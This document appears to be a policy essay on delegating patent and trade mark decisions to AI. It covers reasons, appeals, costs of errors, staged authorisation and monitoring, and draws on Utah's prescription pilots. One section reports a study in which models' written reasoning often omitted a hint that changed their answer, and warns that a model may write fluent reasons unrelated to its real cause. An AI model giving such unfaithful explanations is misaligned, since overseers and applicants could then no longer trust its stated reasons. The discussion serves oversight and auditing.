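Even careful examiners will let some of a system's mistakes through. The party who receives a wrong decision often knows the product and its market better than anyone at the office, so she may be the first to see what went wrong. To get the decision corrected, she needs to know that a system made it, what evidence and grounds it relied on, and who can change it. She also needs a chance to answer before the office decides against her. Patent and trade mark law already provides for most of this, though it was written with human officials in mind.

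### What the right to be heard requires

Article 113(1) of the European Patent Convention, set out in *Chapter I* of the EPO's common procedural rules, lets the EPO base a decision only on grounds or evidence that the parties have had a chance to comment on. According to the EPO's *Right to be heard in opposition proceedings*, "grounds" means the essential legal and factual reasoning, so naming the requirement that an application fails is not enough. Before an AI system could refuse the parasol claim as obvious, it would have to send the company the old hinge patent, the tripod catalogue and the argument for combining them, then wait for an answer.

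Other systems have similar rules. *EUIPO v Puma* (2018), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, quotes an almost identical provision for EU trade marks, now in Article 94 of the regulation. Section 33(4) of Australia's Trade Marks Act forbids the Registrar to reject an application without giving the applicant an opportunity to be heard. Section 132 of the US Patent Act requires the office to state its reasons for a rejection, supply useful references, and examine the application again if the applicant persists.

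An office has these duties even when its AI system reports a very high confidence score. *Right to be heard*, a chapter of the EPO's case-law digest, explains that the right applies whatever the merits of a party's submissions. A system that gives a refusal a 99.9% confidence score must still send its objection and read the reply.

An AI system must also read the right version of the application. Under Article 113(2), the EPO may decide only on the text that the applicant has submitted or agreed to. Just Patent Law's *t 165316 refused text not on file* (2016) reports a case in which human examiners refused a set of claims without establishing whether the applicant still wanted a decision on those claims. A program could easily repeat that mistake if it read a superseded amendment.

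The law gives less guidance on telling parties that a machine decided, and the closest rules concern naming the officials responsible. The EPO's *T 1713/20* explains that examiners sign a decision to identify themselves as its authors and to accept responsibility for its content. The board considered a missing signature serious enough to raise even though the appellant had not. For EU designs, IPPT's *Article 62* reproduces a rule under which a printed seal can replace the signature, but the decision must still name the official responsible. If an office put an examiner's name on a refusal that she never saw, it would mislead the applicant about who made the decision, which these rules exist to record. An honest notice would state that a program decided and name the official responsible for the decision.

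### Two refusals of SOLFOLD

Suppose that an office refuses to register SOLFOLD for parasols because of SUNFOLD, after the company has replied to an objection. Here is an inadequate refusal:

> We refuse your application for SOLFOLD. The mark is too similar to one or more earlier marks (similarity score 0.87). Our earlier letters give the reasons. Your reply contains no convincing arguments.

The company cannot tell which earlier mark caused the problem, and the score does not correspond to any legal test. In patent cases, EPO boards have rejected wording similar to the refusal's last two sentences. Just Patent Law (2018) quotes a decision holding that a refusal is not properly reasoned if it only refers to earlier letters and leaves the parties to guess which reasons mattered. In T 70/02, described in the EPO's *Reasons for the decision*, the board also found it inadequate for examiners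 to dismiss an applicant's detailed letters by saying that they contained no convincing arguments.

An adequate refusal need not be long:

> A computer program made this decision on the Registrar's behalf. We refuse SOLFOLD for parasols because buyers are likely to confuse it with SUNFOLD, which another firm has registered for awnings. Both names have seven letters and differ only in the second and third. Both suggest something that folds, and Spanish speakers will recognise a reference to the sun in both. You argued that parasols and awnings are sold in different shops. The three retail catalogues we sent with our objection show them side by side, and you did not dispute the catalogues. You can ask Ms Okafor to reconsider this decision, which she has the power to replace, or you can appeal by 30 June.

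The company might still disagree, but it knows which points to contest. It could produce evidence that the catalogues are unusual, or give up parasols and keep garden chairs. The letter also meets the standard in xepc.eu's *Deficient reasons sufficient for the purposes of Rule 111(2) EPC?*, an unofficial copy of EPO case law. That standard requires the essential facts, evidence and arguments, and a logical chain from them to the conclusion. The same page records a few decisions in which boards accepted much poorer reasoning, so a human refusal is not always as well reasoned as the rule suggests.

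AI may well improve on some of the reasons that offices now give. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that people refused a benefit often receive only boilerplate, and that a language model could write each person an individual explanation far more cheaply than an official could. He adds that such explanations would also help people notice mistakes and limit their appeals to the points in dispute.

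### Reasons, causes and source code

"Explanation" can mean the legal reasons in a letter like this one, an account of how the model arrived at its answer, or publication of the model. The applicant needs the legal reasons to know what to argue or amend. An engineer looking for a fault needs the account of how the model arrived at its answer, which might be that it gives too little weight to foreign words because few of its training files contained any. Publication would release the code, the training data and the numerical weights the model learned, which would let researchers test the model and competitors copy it.

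Rai uses a similar distinction to argue that a patent office can explain its prior art search adequately without making everything public. The examiner gives reasons for the rejection, and the applicant can dispute the documents themselves without knowing how the software found them. Releasing a learning program's source code would add little, because the code shows how the program learns but not the decision rule it drew from its data. Rai argues that the office should still inspect every part of a supplier's system, let courts examine it in private, and publish data on its performance.

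Rai makes an exception for documents from distant fields. American examiners can reject a claim as obvious only on the basis of prior art that comes from the inventor's own field or is reasonably pertinent to the problem. If the company objected that parasol designers have no reason to read tripod catalogues, the office might have to show why its software treated the two as related. Even then, she thinks a general account of how the model works and what it was trained on would probably be enough.

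Rai sees two drawbacks to full transparency. First, it might deter suppliers. In 2018 the USPTO told potential suppliers that "Black box solutions will not be accepted." AI Patents, which had won a contract in 2016 to develop a search system, did not get another, and said transparency was a sticking point. Second, full transparency would help applicants game the system. Firms already sell tools that use published examination data to help applicants avoid strict groups of examiners. Rai compares this with tax audits, where American courts let the government keep secret the scores it uses to choose which returns to check.

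Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are much more sceptical of such arguments for secrecy in both public and private decision-making. Officials and suppliers may invoke gaming or trade secrets to hide poor work. Harmful gaming, they argue, can occur only if the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it should measure, people can change the feature it uses, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it improves their result without making them more deserving.

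Patent drafting can meet all four conditions. The company gives up nothing by calling the hinge a "lateral articulation member", and the wording may hide the application from a search, but it does not make the invention any newer. Adding the spring lock to the claim, by contrast, narrows what the company wants to own and may make the claim allowable. An office therefore has good reason not to disclose which words confuse its search, but no good reason to hide the legal features it looks for.

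Cofone and Strandburg's argument about trade secrets depends on how the office obtained the system. If the office built it, the public has already paid for it. If a supplier designed it to order, the price can cover the cost of development. Secrecy has a stronger justification for a product that the supplier also sells to others, which would include most commercial language models. Cofone and Strandburg also recommend disclosing different information to different audiences, which is close to Rai's position that courts and agencies should see what competitors do not. All three would publish performance figures, and publishing error rates does not help anyone cheat.

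*Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Zhang, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the compromise. Gaming mostly happens near the line between acceptance and refusal, where a small change can alter the outcome, so an organisation can explain how its model treats examples far from the line while leaving applicants unsure about those close to it. This could work for public guidance, but it would be a poor way to answer an individual applicant. An applicant who narrowly missed acceptance has the most to gain from knowing why, and the right to be heard entitles her to the reasons in her own case.

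Rai's argument assumes that a human examiner reads the documents and reasons from them. If a program did the reasoning too, the office would need a way to tell whether the program's stated reasons affected the result.

### Why a good letter may not show the cause

A language model can write a convincing refusal of SOLFOLD whether or not the comparison with SUNFOLD led to its decision. If the office asks for reasons after the model has chosen an outcome, the model produces text that fits that outcome. Asking it to reason before deciding helps, but the written steps can still omit a factor that determined the outcome.

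*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an office should not assume that a thorough-looking letter gives the real reasons for a decision. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but an office can easily repeat the experiment on its own files.

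People also give reasons that differ from their motives, as Caputo notes, and courts can't observe an examiner's thinking either. If the letter is correct in law and the evidence supports it, the refusal may be right even though the model reached it for a different reason. That difference matters when the model's actual reason would lead to a different decision in the next case than the stated one. Suppose the model actually refused SOLFOLD because the list of goods read like a clumsy translation. The company might follow the letter, give up parasols, and receive a second refusal with a new and equally fluent reason.

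Caputo recommends checking every citation against the file and testing whether the factors named in the explanation affect the system's behaviour in similar cases. For SOLFOLD, the office could replace the awnings in SUNFOLD's registration with bicycle tyres and run the case again. If the system still found confusion, the similarity of the goods probably mattered less than stated in the letter. The office could then restore the awnings and rewrite the company's list in smoother English, which should not change the decision.

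He goes further and argues that courts should not rely mainly on explanations, because asking for them invites reasons made up after the decision. He would have courts presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency has tested its system, recorded changes to it and obtained independent checks, unless a challenger finds a specific flaw. Such an audit is better than a letter at finding hidden faults across thousands of cases. But the parasol company would not learn from it how to amend its claim, and the European rules on reasons would still apply. An office that delegates decisions therefore needs to have its system audited and still give each party reasons.

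### What each remedy can correct

A party who spots a mistake may have several ways to correct it, depending on how far the case has gone.

| Remedy | Who starts it | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an objection | The applicant | A mistake before it becomes a decision | The applicant pays for the reply |
| Substituted decision | The office, perhaps after a complaint | An incorrect computer decision | A party can ask for it but not insist |
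| Appeal to a tribunal or board | A party who lost | The outcome, and often the procedure | It is slow, and winners do not appeal |
| Challenge by a third party | A competitor or the owner of an earlier right | A wrongful grant or registration | Somebody has to notice and pay |

The reply is usually the quickest way to correct a mistake, provided that the person or program reading it can reconsider the objection. A program that only rewords its objection after receiving the company's argument about separate shops has not considered the reply. EPO decisions must deal with at least the main counter-arguments, as the 2016 case about the wrong text also confirmed. A sensible rule would be to send the file to a person if the applicant disputes a computer-written objection and the program proposes to maintain it.

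A substituted decision, in which an official replaces the program's incorrect decision with her own, can be almost as fast. It suits plain mistakes, such as a fee that the system failed to record. It is less suitable when the correction would take something away from a party. The official should hear the applicant before replacing the grant of an extension with a refusal, and should hear a competitor before making a new grant that would revive a right the competitor thought had ended.

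An appeal lets a party have a decision reviewed by someone who did not make it. According to the EPO's *Reimbursement of appeal fees*, inadequate reasons count as a substantial procedural violation, which can lead to a refund of the appeal fee. A board may also send the case back to the department that decided it, as the EPO's *Fundamental deficiencies* describes. If a program made the original decision, it would probably make the same one again when given the unchanged case, so the office should give such cases to an examiner.

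Third parties need information more than the other groups because the office does not write to them. EU trade mark law requires EUIPO to publish its decisions online and to open most files to inspection once the application is public (European Union (2025) has the consolidated text). But the office may withhold draft decisions and internal documents. If it included the AI system's search results among these, a competitor could not find out that the search had missed the most important document.

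Search records in the United States have the same problem. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report for ACUS, the agency that advises the federal government on procedure, explains that American examiners record their searches partly to help people judge a patent's strength in litigation. Readers can see what an examiner tried from a list of keywords, but they learn much less from a note that an AI tool ranked some documents. To replace the lost information, an office could record the tool's version, the collections it searched, the query and the highest-ranked documents.

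### Who pays for a wrong objection

Applicants, rather than the office, may bear the cost of challenging a computer decision. IP Australia gave an assurance that anyone unhappy with such a decision could contact a member of staff, but Mark Summerfield points out in Patentology that the person who does so will usually be the applicant's attorney, who charges for it. If computer-written reports raise objections that an experienced examiner would not have raised, the office can save money while its users lose more. He concludes that the error rate should be extremely low before an office uses such a process.

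In this example with invented figures, an office receives 10,000 applications a year and saves $150 on each, or $1.5 million in total, by having a computer write the first report. Each unnecessary objection costs the applicant $2,000 in attorney's fees and the office $200 to handle the reply.

| Applications with an unnecessary objection | Office's net saving | Applicants' extra cost | Overall result |
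|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.46 million | $0.4 million | Gain of $1.06 million |
| 5% | $1.4 million | $1 million | Gain of $0.4 million |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $2 million | Loss of $0.7 million |

The overall result turns negative at about 6.8% ($150 divided by $2,200). The office's own accounts would still look excellent at 10%. They would look even better if some applicants gave up, because the office would have no replies from them to read. Those applicants, however, would have lost a trade mark they were entitled to.

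Wrongful registrations also shift costs. Under the EU regulation, the party that loses an invalidity case pays the winner's fees and part of its other costs. If a system mistakenly registered FOLDING SHADE and a competitor had the mark cancelled, the owner would pay for the office's mistake. An office can reduce this unfairness by offering a free human check before a full reply is due and pausing the deadline during the check. It could also refund fees when the check shows that the system was wrong. Both measures would move some of the cost of errors to the office's budget, where managers would notice it.

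### When one appeal reveals many errors

An appeal against a human decision usually reveals one examiner's mistake, but a fault in a program may have caused hundreds of other wrong decisions. If a fault led to 400 wrongful refusals and one applicant in ten appealed, 360 refusals would remain uncorrected even if all 40 appeals succeeded. Many of the remaining applicants would not know that they had grounds to appeal, so the office has to find the wrongful refusals from its own records.

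The number of files the office must reopen depends on the fault. For the Canberra time fault, the office could list the late-evening requests from Western Australia and recalculate their dates. If the system misjudged marks with a Spanish word, examiners would have to look at every such mark again, because only some of the decisions would be wrong. If nobody knows what caused the error, the office should start with every decision the same version of the system made on similar files, and narrow the search as it learns more.

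Caputo warns that setting aside every decision by a faulty system could leave large numbers of people without a settled decision, including many the fault never affected, and overwhelm the agency that had to decide again. He would often leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects them, but accepts that a court may have to set them aside if the system has systematically refused people who qualified.

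Wrongful refusals are the easier group for a patent or trade mark office to correct. The office can reopen them on its own initiative, charge nothing and restore the original filing date. But somebody may have relied on the refusal in the meantime. EU trade mark law deals with a similar problem when an owner regains a right after missing a deadline. The owner cannot enforce the right against a third party who, in good faith, put goods on the market under the mark between the loss of the right and the published notice of its return. The same protection would suit rights that an office restores after a computer error.

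Wrongful grants are harder to correct, because the owner may have built a business on the right. Under Article 103 of the regulation, EUIPO can revoke a decision that contains an obvious error of its own, but generally only within a year. The Canberra fault would probably count as obvious, but a poor judgement about similarity might not. After the year has passed, someone else usually has to challenge the grant. An office that finds such a fault too late to revoke the decision should at least tell the right's owner and anyone the records show to be at risk, such as the owner of SUNFOLD, and waive the fee for a challenge.

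One of the best arguments for delegation is that an AI system's errors repeat, so a court that requires an improvement to the algorithm changes every later case the system handles. Caputo argues that correcting one biased official among thousands, by contrast, does little for the wider system of officials and may not even change how that official decides next time.

Correcting the program depends on someone using the result of an appeal to change it. A board that overturns the refusal of SOLFOLD normally decides only that case, and the program will refuse the next similar mark unless the office investigates. A correction can also introduce new errors, for example if engineers improve how the program handles Spanish marks but make it worse at Portuguese ones. Because most appeals come from refused applicants, training the program only on appeals would make it refuse less often, even when it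 should refuse. The office would need to use oppositions and patents that courts later revoke just as much.

### Who answers for it

The official responsible for an AI system can answer for the choice to use it, the tests it passed and how quickly the office acted once it knew of a fault. She cannot honestly vouch for each decision the way an EPO examiner does when signing one. Caputo proposes that agencies record who owns each system, who may authorise changes and who reviews its performance. Without such a record, the head of examination could blame the technical department, which could blame the supplier.

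The supplier should answer to the office under its contract, but an applicant should not have to pursue a company she never dealt with. European law already directs claims for compensation to the office. Article 145 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation makes EUIPO liable for damage that its departments or staff cause in the course of their duties, and Article 9 of the European Patent Convention applies German law to similar claims against the EPO. Damage caused by an AI system would plausibly count as damage caused by the department that runs it, although the system itself is neither a department nor a member of staff.

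Winning damages would still be difficult. An inventor would have to prove that the office should have granted her patent and show what she lost without it, which could cost more than she recovered. For small losses, such as an attorney's fee for answering an objection the office should not have sent, a fixed payment that requires no proof of fault would be more useful than a right to sue.

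## Authorising in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

The official accountable for a system should sign a short authorisation stating which decision the system may make, in which cases, and when it must stop. The office can then widen the system's authority one step at a time, and withdraw it if the system gets worse.

### What the authorisation should contain

A useful model comes from medicine. Utah lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions under a published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a closed list of just over 190 drugs. The contract lasts 12 months, and each month the company must report how many requests the AI approved and denied, and how often physicians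 agreed with each kind of decision. Changes to the plan need written approval, and the state can end the contract at any time for any reason. If the law changes and the parties can't agree on new terms, the contract ends as of the day the new law took effect.

A trade mark office could fit the equivalent on one page. All the details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept a word mark, or refer it to an examiner. The system may not object or refuse. |
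| System | Model version 4.2 with instruction file 17, searching the national register |
| Permitted cases | Words in Latin letters, for goods in classes 18 and 20, where nobody has filed evidence or argument |
| Confidence threshold | 0.97 |
| Responsible official | Deputy Registrar, Trade Marks |
| Expiry | 12 months after signature, with no automatic renewal |
| Monitoring | Examiners recheck 200 acceptances a month, chosen at random |
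| Suspension | Five confirmed errors in a month, one acceptance outside the permitted cases, or any unapproved change to the system |
| Fallback | A named team of examiners who can decide these cases by hand |

SOLFOLD would qualify as a permitted case, but the system should refer it because SUNFOLD is so close.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, recommends keeping an audit trail that users cannot alter. The trail should start with the legal authority for the decision, identify every decision point, and show who changed the system, when and how. Agencies may also need to keep old versions of their rules so that they can decide backdated cases under the law that applied at the time.

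The guide dates from 2007, and even the updated edition mostly assumes a program that follows written rules, each traceable to a section of an Act. A language model has no such rules. The nearest equivalent is a record of the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved, its confidence and its output for every decision, so that an examiner can run the case again. The examiner can do this only while the office can still run the same version. A supplier that hosts the model may retire it before the last appeal is over, so the contract should guarantee access until then.

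The Ombudsman also wants agencies to have a plan for correcting large-scale errors before they switch a system on. The responsible official should refuse to sign until she has seen the plan.

### Four stages of release

| Stage | What the system does | What the office must show before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides live files, with no effect on anyone | The law permits the use, and the system has passed its tests |
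| Drafts with full review | Drafts a decision for an examiner, who checks every one | Its error rate on live files is as low as in the tests, and it refers files outside its task |
| Favourable, reversible decisions | Accepts marks or grants unopposed extensions alone, and refers everything else | Its unaided decisions meet the limit, examiners catch planted errors, and the correction plan and fallback team are ready |
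| Wider authority | Takes on one new type of case or decision at a time | Months of rechecks have stayed within the limit, and the new type has passed the earlier stages itself |

During silent running, the examiners who decide the files do not see the system's answers. Specialists settle disagreements between the examiners and the system afterwards, as they did in the tests. The office also finds out how many live files the system would refer. If it would refer 80% of them, the office may decide that delegation isn't worth the effort.

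The USPTO's plans for its patent tools belong to the second stage. Snell & Wilmer reports that the examiner would remain the author of record and could edit everything a tool wrote.

Examiners' approval of nearly all a system's drafts is poor evidence that it is ready to decide alone, because the approval rate also rises when examiners check less carefully. Suppose the system is wrong in 4% of cases. If examiners catch three-quarters of the errors, it will appear to be wrong in 3%. If they have grown careless and catch only a quarter, it will appear to be wrong in 1%. The office should rely instead on the results of silent running, and keep some files in silent running after examiners start receiving drafts.

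The third stage protects applicants better than it protects the owners of earlier marks. Whenever the system accepts an application, the office could write to the owners of the closest earlier marks. It could also begin by letting the system decide a random tenth of the eligible files and leaving the rest to examiners, which would allow a fair comparison.

At the fourth stage, each extension of the system's authority is a new task. Thousands of correct acceptances for parasols and garden chairs are weak evidence that the system will judge medicines correctly, because the register for medicines is crowded with similar invented names and confusion can injure someone. The office should authorise the system to refuse applications last, if at all.

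Dixon's model of delegation adjusts authority continually instead of in stages. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process it has already validated, and changes the weight as evidence arrives. A registrar must either accept or refuse a trade mark, so she can't average two recommendations, but she could let the system decide a share of the eligible files, such as 40%. In Dixon's simulations, continual adjustment did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the validated process did better. The advantage of written stages for a public office is that an applicant or a court can check whether the office followed them. But the office should be as willing to move a system down a stage as up.

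### Utah's prescriptions

Utah's newest prescribing pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

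The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the reviews a little differently, but also sets conditions for advancing. A pilot can move to the next stage only if physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI did not miss a single "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should have sent the patient to a person.

The same page officially states the principle that confidence should rise with gravity: "the evidence we require rises with the risk." Utah's figures don't follow it neatly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers starting a treatment a heavier responsibility than renewing one. Yet Legion Health's AI, which only renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. These higher thresholds may be reasonable, because an acne cream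 can do less damage than an antidepressant. Even so, the percentages would prove little if another office copied them. A system could pass the first test with four disagreements in 250, but one that physicians would disagree with 3.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting four or fewer.

The Doctronic pilot shows that a first stage can last much longer than its sponsors hope. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that seven months after the pilot began, every renewal still needed a physician's approval. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them, and a founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A patent or trade mark office that made such a change would need to test the system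 again.

Utah has since made it harder for Doctronic to move beyond the first stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. The state has also removed two drugs from the list. A trade mark office should likewise count results separately for each type of case. Otherwise, a good record on common words could qualify the system to decide cases involving surnames or foreign words.

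The pilots have critics. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic programme immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The state later set up a joint working group with the board. An office can avoid much of this conflict by involving examiners and attorneys before silent running starts. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in designs like these, human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. That is true of any delegation, and how much it matters depends on whether the occasional checks would reveal that a system had got worse.

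### How many rechecks it takes to notice

Suppose the trade mark system accepts 5,000 applications a month by itself. Examiners recheck 200 of them, and the office suspends the system if they find five or more errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the probability of a suspension in a given month is

1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *q*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>200 − *k*</sup>,

where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to 4 and C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* files from 200.

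At an error rate of 1%, examiners would find an average of two errors a month, but chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, the rule would detect the increase in about 72% of months. The next table shows how a larger sample improves detection when the suspension limit is raised to keep false alarms at or below about 5%.

| Files rechecked a month | Errors that trigger suspension | False alarm (true rate 1%) | Caught if the rate is 2% | Caught if the rate is 3% |
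|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 400 | 8 | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 800 | 14 | 3% | 73% | 99% |

At half an hour per file, checking the three samples takes 100, 200 and 400 hours a month. Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 files is worth the extra time if the office is mainly worried about a rise to 3%. With 200 files, the office would miss such a rise in more than a quarter of months, and in each of those months the system would wrongly accept about 150 marks instead of 50. Doubling again to 800 files adds twice as many hours as the first doubling but raises the chance of detecting a rise to 3% by only eight percentage points. A rise to 2% is much harder to detect, and the office would miss it in about a quarter of months even with 800 files.

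A 5% false alarm rate also means that a system that never got worse would have a 47% chance of being suspended at least once in a year. The first response should therefore be one the office can manage, such as returning the system to drafts with full review while examiners recheck another 200 recent decisions.

The rule for restarting should be stricter than the rule for stopping. If the office restarted any system with fewer than five errors in the new sample, a system with a 3% error rate would pass 28% of the time. Allowing at most two errors would reduce that to 6%. Under that limit, a system with a 1% error rate would pass 68% of the time and otherwise need a further check.

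The examiners who recheck decisions also make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 2% of correct decisions, a system with a 1% error rate will appear to have an error rate of about 3%, and the office will suspend it in most months. A second examiner should confirm each supposed error blind before the office counts it.

Errors also differ in seriousness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, says the company graded its disagreements with physicians by medical risk. At about three months, none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". A trade mark office could also grade errors by seriousness, since accepting a near-copy of a famous mark is worse than accepting a slightly descriptive name.

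An office should suspend the system immediately after some events, rather than wait for the monthly count. In Utah's acne pilot, full physician review resumes immediately after a severe adverse event. A trade mark office might do the same after a single acceptance outside the permitted cases, since that would show that the limits on the system have failed. The Ombudsman also suggests monitoring complaints. They can reveal a fault that affects too few people to show up in a random sample, though people rarely complain about decisions in their favour.

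### What changes after launch

A system can become less reliable even if nobody at the office touches it.

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of filing | Referrals jump, or the mix of words and goods moves away from the test cases | Send the new kind to examiners until tests cover it |
| Applicants who write for the system | An odd phrase spreads through filings from unrelated firms, and those filings succeed unusually often | Recheck every filing that contains it, and refer new ones until the trick stops working |
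| Supplier updates | A fixed set of old files, rerun every night, produces different answers | Go back to the approved version or suspend the system, then test the new version |
| New case law | A lawyer who reads new judgments finds one that changes the legal test | Refer the affected cases to examiners the same day |
| Loss of examiners | Decisions made by hand take longer and contain more mistakes | Return more files to people before widening the system's authority |

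A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the office should first measure how many answers normally change between nightly reruns. If three in 300 usually change and one night 20 do, the supplier has probably altered something, even if the version number is the same.

The monthly rechecks may miss a court judgment that changes the law, because examiners who have not heard about it will apply the old test and agree with the system. The office therefore needs a lawyer with the power to stop the affected decisions.

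The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends being able to turn off parts of a system while staff update its rules. This is simple for a program with a separate rule for each question, but a language model that judges a whole application has no separate part to turn off. The office can get the same effect by sorting applications before they reach the model. If a court changed how examiners must treat foreign words, a filter could send every mark containing a foreign word to a person while the model handled the rest.

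### Keeping people who can take the work back

A suspension rule is credible only if the office has enough examiners to take over when the system is suspended. At half an hour per file, 5,000 applications a month require about 18 full-time examiners. If the office has kept only four trained examiners, they will decide about 1,100, and the backlog will grow by nearly 3,900 a month. Managers who expect this will be tempted to explain away the fifth error. The official who can suspend the system should therefore not be responsible for the backlog.

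A trade mark applicant can usually wait a few more weeks for acceptance without much harm, so the office doesn't need to keep all 18 examiners idle. It can decide in advance how long a queue it will tolerate and which examiners it would borrow from other work. For decisions with short deadlines, however, the fallback team has to be large enough to keep up from the first day. If an update caused the fault, the office may be able to restore the previous approved version.

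An office that relies on an AI system can lose decision-making skills as well as staff. The Ombudsman expects agencies to have trained officers who can make a decision manually and explain it to the applicant. The office could check whether its officers can still do this by switching the system off for a day each quarter and comparing the team's speed and error rate with earlier drills. If the results get worse, the office has become too dependent on the system to withdraw it safely, even if the system is working well.

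### The end of the USPTO's search pilot

The USPTO recently ended an AI pilot, but the software was a search aid and did not make decisions. Starting in October 2025, it sent applicants up to ten ranked documents before examination, so that they could amend or abandon an application early. The USPTO planned to accept at least 3,200 applications, with 400 or more from each technology center, and extended the pilot to 1 June 2026 to gather more information on whether it worked.

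By 16 April the office had received only 169 petitions to take part. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) takes this as a sign that attorneys doubted the quality of the results. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO* reports that the office granted 76 of the petitions and has published little since the pilot closed. The article infers that lack of interest ended the project. This is plausible, but the low grant rate suggests that the entry conditions also limited the number of participants.

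Nobody lost a right because of this pilot, but 76 applications are too few to learn much from. Even if the software had found the most important document every time, its true miss rate could still be nearly 4%. Eight technology centers would average fewer than ten applications each. Silent running avoids this problem because it uses the office's ordinary files and doesn't depend on volunteers.

An authorisation should also require that, when a system's term ends, the office publish what it learned, including why the system stopped. Doctronic's contract gives the company 30 days after the end date to send the state a written report covering any harm to users, complaints and legal action.
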